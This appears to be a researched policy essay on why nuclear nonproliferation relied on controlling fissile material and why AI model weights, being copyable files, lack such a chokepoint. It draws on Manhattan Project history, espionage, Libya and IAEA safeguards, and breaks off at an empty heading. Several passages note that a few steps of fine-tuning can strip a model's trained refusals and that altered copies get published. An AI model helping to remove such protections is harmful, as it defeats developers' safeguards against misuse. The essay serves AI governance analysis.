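# Material chokepoints in nuclear nonproliferation and the absence of one for AI weights

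## What do a nuclear weapon and a trained AI model each depend on?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. Governments pursue it partly through treaties and alliances and partly by controlling materials. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and few suppliers can make either. This makes fissile material a chokepoint, an input that a technology requires and few can make, so controlling the input gives control of the technology.

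Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Several of them look for a chokepoint in AI development, usually the supply of advanced chips. Critics answer that the two fields are too different to compare, since a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of military device, while AI has uses across the whole economy, is built by private companies, and would be hard for inspectors to detect. Hatz accepts these differences and finds them useful, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. For the spread of dangerous technology, the most important practical difference is that a trained AI model is a computer file that can be copied, while enriched uranium is a physical substance.

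### The bomb: design, material, skill

A state that wants a first nuclear weapon needs a workable design, enough fissile material, and engineers who can turn the two into a device that goes off when it should.

Design is the easy part of building a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American think tank, judged that most states could draw the blueprint of an early atomic bomb, and noted that some American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress, takes the same view. Governments still kept specific details secret, but the basic principles had circulated for decades and could no longer be controlled, and a dedicated research programme could work out the engineering details.

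Fissile material is the scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment divided the work into producing the material, building the weapon, and fitting it to a delivery system, and judged producing the material the hardest stage. The Carnegie Endowment called it the major technical barrier. *Fissile Materials Basics*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes the same point about terrorists, who would have to produce the material or steal it.

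Engineering skill cannot replace fissile material, but once the material is available, skill mostly decides how good the weapon will be. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that building a reliable weapon an army would accept takes a technical team, special facilities and money, and is probably beyond one person in a home workshop. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a competent designer could have high confidence in a fairly crude fission weapon without a nuclear test. Testing matters much more for light missile warheads and thermonuclear weapons.

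Two routes lead to that material, and both begin with natural uranium. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The first route, enrichment, raises the share of uranium-235. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent and for weapon-grade uranium at more than 90 per cent, and estimates that a first-generation weapon needs about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. In the second route, some of the uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends, because power stations also use enriched uranium as fuel and some use plutonium. The International Atomic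 Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore applies safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use.

### The model: training, weights, inference

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and software that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out more or less random. In training, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of data, much of it text from the internet, measures the error in its outputs, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the technical inputs as data, algorithms (the procedures the developer applies to the data) and compute, the processing power of AI chips. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

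The main training run takes more compute than any other stage of a model's development. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples and takes much less compute. Fine-tuning can make the model more useful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals, along with filters and other limits the developer places around the model, are its built-in protections.

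When training ends, the weights stop changing, and they are all the developer needs to keep. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, defines weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model without the training data, the training code or the data center where it was trained.

Using a trained model to get answers or actions is called inference, and it needs chips too. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but companies answer so many requests that Sastry and colleagues estimate most AI compute already went to inference in 2024. The compute behind a single answer can also grow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers getting better results by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it replies. Someone who has the weights of a large model therefore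 still needs hardware, and how much depends on how many copies they want to run and how fast.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own machines. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor what they do, refuse them access, or withdraw the model. A rival can still copy much of a stronger model's ability without the weights by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, a method called distillation.

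A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and publishing them is called a release. Such models are commonly called "open source", but this is usually inaccurate because developers rarely publish the training data and code as well. A company may publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 and promised to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

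Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Some developers therefore release models in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the research group Concordia AI, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights last. In a leak, the weights leave the developer's control without its consent, through theft or unauthorised disclosure.

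### The two production chains side by side

| | Fissile material | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Natural uranium | Data |
| Costly step | Enrichment, or irradiation in a reactor followed by reprocessing | Training on large numbers of AI chips |
| Product | Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | Weights |
| Can the holder copy the product? | No, each further kilogram takes the same work again | Yes, like any file, at almost no cost |
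| Does use consume the product? | Yes, a bomb destroys its material | No, any number of copies can run at once, each on its own hardware |

The weights are what economists call non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Sastry and colleagues put data, algorithms and trained models in this class and contrast them with chips, which are tangible and which sellers can withhold and inspectors can count. So in the AI column, only the training row has a physical bottleneck.

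The columns also end at different stages. Highly enriched uranium still has to be built into a weapon, whereas trained weights are close to usable, and their holder needs suitable hardware and ordinary software to run them.

### The argument in steps

The worry about AI weights that nuclear history suggests goes like this:

1. Knowledge of how to design a nuclear weapon leaked early and often, so secrecy did not keep other states from learning it.
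2. A state with the knowledge still had to make or steal fissile material, and every bomb needed its own supply.
3. Fissile material came from conspicuous plants and few suppliers, which governments could watch and restrict. Very little of it leaked, and partly for that reason few states built the bomb.
4. Training is the costly step in making an AI model, and the weights hold its result.
5. Weights copy at almost no cost, and whoever holds them can run the model without repeating the training.
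6. Someone who obtains the weights therefore meets no second barrier like fissile material. Secrecy about weights has to do alone what secrecy and control of material did together for the bomb.

Nobody seriously disputes that each bomb needs its own fissile material or that files can be copied. The other steps in the argument draw objections, some of them important.

Step 3 may give control of the material too much credit. Although the Office of Technology Assessment stressed fissile material, it warned that non-technical considerations may dominate both a country's decision to seek nuclear weapons and its chances of success. These include the ability to run long and complex projects, access to foreign trade, and the consequences of getting caught. Most states may never have wanted the bomb enough to try. If so, control of fissile material achieved less than the argument supposes, and the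 lack of a similar control for AI matters less. But nearly every state and large company wants capable AI for ordinary reasons, so a lack of demand will not slow its spread. Step 1 is also open to doubt, because historians still disagree about whether early secrecy delayed proliferation.

Step 4 pairs weights with fissile material, but many authors would pair chips with it instead, as do most of the works in Hatz's review that borrow from nonproliferation. On their view, AI does have a material chokepoint, which comes before training. Controlling chips could limit who produces dangerous weights, but it does much less about weights that already exist, unless it can also limit who runs them.

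The problem with step 5 is running the models. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also explain that part of this barrier can fall when one professional team removes the built-in protections and publishes the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download without special skill. The expertise is therefore needed only once, but every user who wants to run the model on their own machines needs the hardware.

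The conclusion in step 6 also needs a qualification, because a harmful act seldom requires only running a model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) notes that the path to a catastrophe often involves many elements outside the model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and materials, whereas someone who wants to break into computer networks may need little beyond the model and an internet connection.

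### One threshold for building, another for releasing

The argument applies most strongly to developers that would build a dangerous model but not release it. Several leading companies publish frameworks that commit them to act when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called thresholds. Some of these frameworks treat building a model separately from giving others access to it.

Meta's 2025 framework had a "high" threshold for a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack without enabling anyone to carry one out. Meta would not release such a model and would limit access to a core research team. The "critical" threshold was for a model that would uniquely enable an attack and whose risk could not be reduced, and there Meta would stop development. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the division but replaces "stop development" with a rule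 that development may proceed only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model of "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical" it also requires protective measures during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

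A release threshold looser than the building threshold would have no effect, because the developer would have stopped before it had anything to release. In practice the release threshold is stricter, so there are models that a developer may build and study but not release. Such a model is a file on the developer's machines. If the file leaks, the damage can be smaller than from a public release, because the thief may keep it private. But the developer cannot recall a leaked model any more than a released one. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove the refusals a developer trained in, so it cannot count on those either.

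There is a separate dispute about how strict the release threshold should be. Meta says its standards apply across its frontier deployments, whether open, controlled-access or closed. Tse and colleagues think a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer cannot monitor users afterwards and because the relevant ability is whatever a well-resourced actor could draw out by further training. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Meta also requires its mitigations to suit the way it deploys the model, and far fewer mitigations work on weights that anyone can alter.

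The expected harm of holding a dangerous secret is p × q × H, where p is the chance that it gets out, q is the chance that whoever obtains it can turn it into a working capability, and H is the harm if they do. For a bomb design, q was low because the thief still needed fissile material. For weights, q is the chance of finding enough chips and skill to run the model, which may be close to one for a capable state or a large company. A developer that keeps a dangerous model can make up for the missing material barrier only by lowering p through better security. If it cannot make p small enough, the threshold for building has to come down towards the threshold for release.

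## Did nuclear secrecy ever hold on its own?

In the spring of 1939 there was no fissile material to control, because nobody had made any. Physicists had learned a few months earlier that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission, and some feared what an army might do with the discovery. Secrecy was their only means of control. Their attempt is the closest thing in nuclear history to a test of secrecy without material controls. It failed within weeks, though a second attempt a year later did better.

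### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was behind both attempts. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the episode from private papers and interviews. Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!"

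Whether fission could sustain itself depended on how many new neutrons each split nucleus released. By mid-March Columbia and a Paris team under Frédéric Joliot had both found that fission released some, and that same week German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard's circle then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to the journals, to fix the date of discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, as did a competing group in Washington.

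Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They also believed in open science and needed published discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. They did not think that papers passed around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. On 22 April they reported in *Nature* that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may have helped to start Soviet work too.

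The second attempt came in 1940, when Europe was at war but American journals were still printing fission research. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and graphite, a form of carbon, looked like the only practical choice. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. German physicists made their own measurement later that year, got it wrong, and abandoned carbon for heavy water, which they never had enough of.

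Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that in effect pointed out the route to plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related result without noticing the connection. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that screened American fission papers before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, without any government involvement.

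It is hard to tell how much this achieved. Weart says only that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of American nuclear secrecy, argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that the Germans were wrong about several things, but that it mattered much more that they never came near an industrial programme. The two explanations overlap, since a country without a working reactor cannot build a plutonium industry. But Germany had no large enrichment plant either, and the carbon figure had no bearing on that.

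The most valuable secret of 1940 was therefore about how to make fissile material.

### What the Smyth Report left out

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published its own account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bombs. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the physicist Henry Smyth, covers the work from its beginning. It even mentions a 1939 recommendation to buy four tons of graphite so that scientists could measure how carbon absorbs neutrons, a measurement whose result Columbia had kept secret in 1940.

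Publishing the Smyth Report was less reckless than it sounds. According to Wellerstein, the report was heavy on physics because that was the easiest part to declassify. Physicists around the world already knew about chain reactions and the basic ideas behind enrichment and reactors, or could work them out. Smyth left out the chemistry, metallurgy, engineering know-how and construction of the large production plants. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that the report had little on the plutonium bomb, and he counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

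*Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025), a post on Wellerstein's blog, explains that production rates were among the most closely guarded nuclear secrets of the Cold War because anyone who knew them could estimate the size of the stockpile.

### Soviet espionage

Soviet intelligence knew about Western work on the bomb by September 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, was reading about 3,000 pages of newly arrived material. In June 1945, a month before the first test of the plutonium bomb, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. After the war a Soviet physicist found some 10,000 pages in the safes of the secret police, most of them classified American reports. Both page counts come from *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's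 notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb.

Even though secrecy had failed almost completely, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original, as the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Stalin gave the work top priority and his physicists were among the best in Europe, but they still had to build a plutonium industry in a country the war had wrecked.

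American forecasters expected the Soviet bomb to take longer than it did. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at a philanthropic foundation, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a US intelligence report of 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. An adviser named Read had been more dismissive, telling General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that even with exact blueprints the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things", according to War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy. Read was right that the plants were the hard part, but he badly underrated Soviet engineers.

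Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years on its first atomic bomb. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can know how long the programme would have taken without the spies. The saving was small for so large a theft, probably because Soviet engineers could learn from the stolen papers which methods worked but still had to obtain uranium and build reactors.

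### Information that is secret from the start

In 1946, the year the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international control of fissile material, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The Act, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category of information called Restricted Data that covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy.

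Most government information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works privately and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, examines whether the doctrine could cover AI models and sets out the penalties for violating it. Anyone who communicates such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, risks fines and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block an imminent violation. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

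By then officials had their own evidence of how much outsiders could work out. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres of weapon design, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the period's term for whichever state would get the bomb next. Livermore asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, for a credible weapon design using only open literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The design had to have a "militarily significant" yield, large enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified records, has collected the material on the experiment that censors have released.

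The managers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression would give them a hint. The physicists had to avoid all classified information, but they had unclassified computer support. They also knew that a bomb was possible and could draw on twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors, advantages any state would have today. They chose a plutonium weapon, the harder of the two wartime types, partly because it was the more interesting problem. The project was planned for one year but took three. In April 1967 they submitted their design to a "hypothetical test", in which the laboratory worked out on paper what the device would do.

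Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran designer at Livermore, told the team its design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, was not convinced, because two Livermore reviewers had disagreed with the team's numbers and thought its confidence in the yield unwarranted, and nothing in the heavily censored report suggested that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work. The papers published in 2025 weaken that last point, since they show that Frank told officials in classified briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and that a State Department notice called the design workable. However, nobody outside government has seen the calculations. Frank also warned against concluding that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in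 the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

Under the born secret doctrine, anything the team produced would be Restricted Data, so its members received security clearances. Almost 60 years later, the Department of Energy still withheld even the list of published works they had read.

The courts tested the "born secret" doctrine in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer for the magazine *The Progressive*, had pieced together an explanation of the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews with scientists and government employees. The Department of Energy sued to stop publication. It conceded that the information was in the public domain but argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. About six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information,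 the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article. The case ended before any higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

### Where the money went

The Nth Country team also estimated the cost of what its imaginary state would have to build, and plutonium was by far the largest expense. A reactor and processing plants for making five to ten weapons a year would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run.

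Manhattan Project spending followed the same pattern. The table takes Wellerstein's figures for spending by site up to the end of 1945 and groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,005 | 53% |
| Shared utilities, headquarters and laboratory at Oak Ridge | 183 | 10% |
| Plutonium production at Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% |
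| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, the design laboratory | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Wellerstein estimates that about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending went on the plants for making fissile material, roughly twenty times what was spent at Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of the total went on construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on operations. The physicist Niels Bohr reportedly told a colleague that the Americans had turned their whole country into a factory, as he had said they would have to.

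Budget share is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a cheap step can still be hard. The figures also include money the United States spent because it did not know which methods would work. It paid for three enrichment plants, a plutonium complex and a heavy water back-up in case graphite failed, while a later state that knew which methods worked could have built one. Even so, skipping the design work would have saved the Americans at most 4 per cent of the budget.

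### Libya had the drawings

At the end of 2001 or early in 2002, Libya received documents on the design and fabrication of a nuclear weapon. They came through the black-market network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who also sold Libya enrichment centrifuges. The IAEA reported in 2004 that Libya told inspectors it had done nothing to check whether the documents were credible or useful. Libya renounced its weapons programme at the end of 2003.

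This is probably the nearest historical parallel to a leaked model, because much of the network's information was electronic. IAEA officials said this made it easier to use and spread, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. In the previous section's notation, p had reached one because the secret was out, but q, the chance of turning it into a weapon, stayed close to zero. Libya had never managed to make uranium hexafluoride, the compound centrifuges process. According to the Arms Control Association, Libya sent uranium abroad for processing in 1985 and bought two more shipments of the compound from Khan's network in 2000 and 2001. In 2008 the IAEA concluded that Libya's capabilities were unsuited to designing or manufacturing weapon components, Arab News reported.

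Lack of material does not fully explain Libya's failure to build a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes in their own records, blames the weakness of the Libyan state. She argues in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to Get the Bomb* that dictators in weak states lack the institutions to manage such a project, even with a great deal of foreign help. Libya also had little time to use the drawings, since it gave up within about two years of receiving them. A better organised state might have got much more out of them, though it would still have needed enriched uranium before they were of any use.

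### Skills that no document carries

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is a barrier to building the bomb. This would be a second barrier besides fissile material, which seems to be the only real one left after the Soviet and Libyan cases. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If weapon design depends on it, even complete documents are not enough, and a world that stopped training designers would in a qualified sense "uninvent" the bomb.

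Physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the fissile material, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. Britain had sent scientists there and later tried to copy a bomb they had seen designed, but the American Atomic Energy Act cut it off from further help, and the work took longer than the Manhattan Project.

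It is hard to separate the effects of skill and material in these cases, because Britain and the Soviet Union were building their plants while they were acquiring the skill. Livermore is a better test. When the laboratory opened in 1952, it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and the American programme already had a plutonium industry. Yet Livermore's first two tests fizzled, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Livermore was attempting unfamiliar designs, however, which made failure more likely, and it later became a leading weapons laboratory.

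According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis judges that this barely sped up Pakistan's programme. If both are right, a state can have a design and the material and still need years to learn how to build a bomb. But the evidence is thin, and Pakistan may have had political reasons to wait.

Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it. Early attempts fail more often and cost more, which gives other governments time to act. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. The barrier also weakens over time. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with a feel for the procedure, but now any laboratory can buy a machine.

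In a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store in documents or computer files. A trained AI model does not fit this division. Nobody can write out what it has learned, yet someone who only wants to run it gets much of the skill with the file.

### What secrecy bought

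A state could work out a bomb design for itself with relatively little effort. If Frank's verdict was right, it took about three person-years of work by very good young physicists. If Wellerstein's doubts were right, a state would have needed a more experienced team, which would still have cost little next to a $60 million plutonium complex. A state can design its weapon while it builds its plants, so a stolen design brings the first bomb forward only if the design would otherwise have been finished last. The most successful espionage on record saved the Soviet Union a year or two, which is probably close to the most time a design leak could have saved a capable state.

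Secrets about production mattered more. Withholding one number about graphite may have helped to keep Germany from building a reactor, and later programmes spent most of their money rediscovering or buying the plant engineering that Smyth left out. Fissile material was hard to make partly because the few who knew how kept their methods secret, so secrecy and the material barrier supported each other. The argument in the previous section oversimplifies by treating them as separate.

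Robichaud argues that only nine countries have the bomb mainly for political reasons. Most states weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against it, and governments spent decades building the alliances, export rules and treaties that encouraged that choice. Delay helped by giving them time to do this. In every case here, though, the delay after a leak came from work the recipient still had to do, whether building plants or training designers.

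## How does control of fissile material work, and how well has it held?

Design secrets leaked, but every recipient still had to make the fissile material, and governments set out to control that work. The US State Department commissioned the first full plan from a board of five consultants in January 1946. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee, chaired the board, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, was a member. The plan is called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official who headed the committee above the board.

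### A plan to own the dangerous parts

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) assumed that competent scientists everywhere already knew the main principles of atomic energy, so they looked for something to control that could not spread as ideas do. They chose uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either metal occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the area anyone would have to watch. They remarked that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

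The board first studied a treaty against atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected inspection as the sole means of control. A reactor that makes power can also make plutonium, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. By one estimate, watching a single enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The board doubted that good engineers would want such a dreary job.

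It instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity. Nations could keep the safer activities, such as medical research and small reactors. The plan's attraction was that it would make cheating easy to recognise, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

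No such Authority was ever created. According to Robichaud's account in Asterisk, neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, wrote that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

The board had also noticed a weakness in its reasoning. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The board thought this would probably always be true, but added that it was "not a law of nature".

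### Denaturing

The board wanted fissile material that would run a reactor but not a bomb, so that nations would still have something useful to do. It put some hope in denaturing, which means mixing in another isotope of the same element that spoils the material for bombs but does little harm in a reactor. Ordinary chemical methods cannot remove the added isotope, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically. The board guessed that a government that seized denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

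The public read more into this than the board had written, and General Groves called in twelve Manhattan Project scientists to clear it up. The State Department (1946) published their statement less than two weeks after the report itself. Board members Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas both signed it. The scientists explained that removing the denaturant takes a plant of the same general type as Oak Ridge, though smaller, and that building and running one would probably take one to three years. Unless others could be reasonably sure that a country did not already have such a plant, they thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay. They added that denaturing some materials would only weaken a weapon made from them.

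Denaturing still helps with uranium but has largely failed with plutonium. Uranium fuel for power stations is still mostly uranium-238, which makes it useless in a bomb until someone enriches it further. The IAEA applies the same threshold to all plutonium unless at least 80 per cent of it is one unusual isotope, plutonium-238, so a state gains almost nothing by mixing in other isotopes.

Denaturing is the nearest nuclear equivalent of the built-in protections in an AI model, since both are meant to let people use a product while preventing dangerous uses. But restoring denatured uranium takes an enrichment plant, while a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove a model's refusals.

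### How IAEA safeguards work

The system that developed later looks much like the one the board rejected. In the 1950s the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme, and enrichment plants and reactors stayed under national control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

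Control starts when each state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how the plants that handle it are designed. The IAEA bases all its verification on these declarations.

Next comes material accountancy, which resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides a plant into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and at intervals measures everything inside. The inspectors then look at the material unaccounted for:

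material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks inside pipes. The operator, the state and the IAEA therefore compare it with the error they expect from the measurements. Accounting is easy at a power station, where the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that an inspector can count, but much harder at plants that handle powder, liquid or gas. If a plant processes 2,000 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakings and its measurement errors add up to half a per cent, the uncertainty is 10 kilograms, which is more than the IAEA thinks a state needs for one bomb.

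Inspectors use seals and cameras to catch what the material accounts miss. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. Without them, an operator could replace real fuel with dummies or borrow material from another site on the day of the inspection. The IAEA lists both as concealment methods.

Inspectors then visit the plant, where they compare its books with the state's reports, count items, take their own measurements, send samples to laboratories and check the seals. Some visits are scheduled and others come at short notice.

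Two quantities determine how intensively IAEA inspectors check nuclear material. The significant quantity is roughly the amount of material for which the IAEA cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts, on the pessimistic assumption that it has already built and tested everything else.

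| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so 25 kilograms is about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 per cent enrichment. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the timeliness goal, which is the time inspectors allow themselves to detect a diversion by the state, should roughly match the conversion time. The goal is therefore strictest for material that is closest to a weapon. Inspectors can accept a longer delay where the IAEA is satisfied that the state has no hidden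 material or activities.

The IAEA compares itself to an auditor, and expects the risk of early detection to deter the few governments that might be tempted to divert material. It has no power to stop a state that goes ahead. An inspector's finding goes to the agency's board and perhaps to the UN Security Council, and governments decide how to respond.

The bigger flaw was that inspectors checked only what states had declared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) reports that Iraq was found after the 1991 Gulf War to have run a large secret weapons programme, part of it close to the research sites that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had learned little about the rest of the country from the material at the declared sites.

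In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and about 140 states have accepted it. For those states the agency can confirm that the declared material is in place and can also draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. A state that has not accepted the protocol can keep a basic agreement and limit what inspectors see.

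According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, IAEA safeguards cover nearly the whole world, but most states with nuclear weapons are exceptions. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA verifies only particular items and facilities. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards.

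### Suppliers and guards

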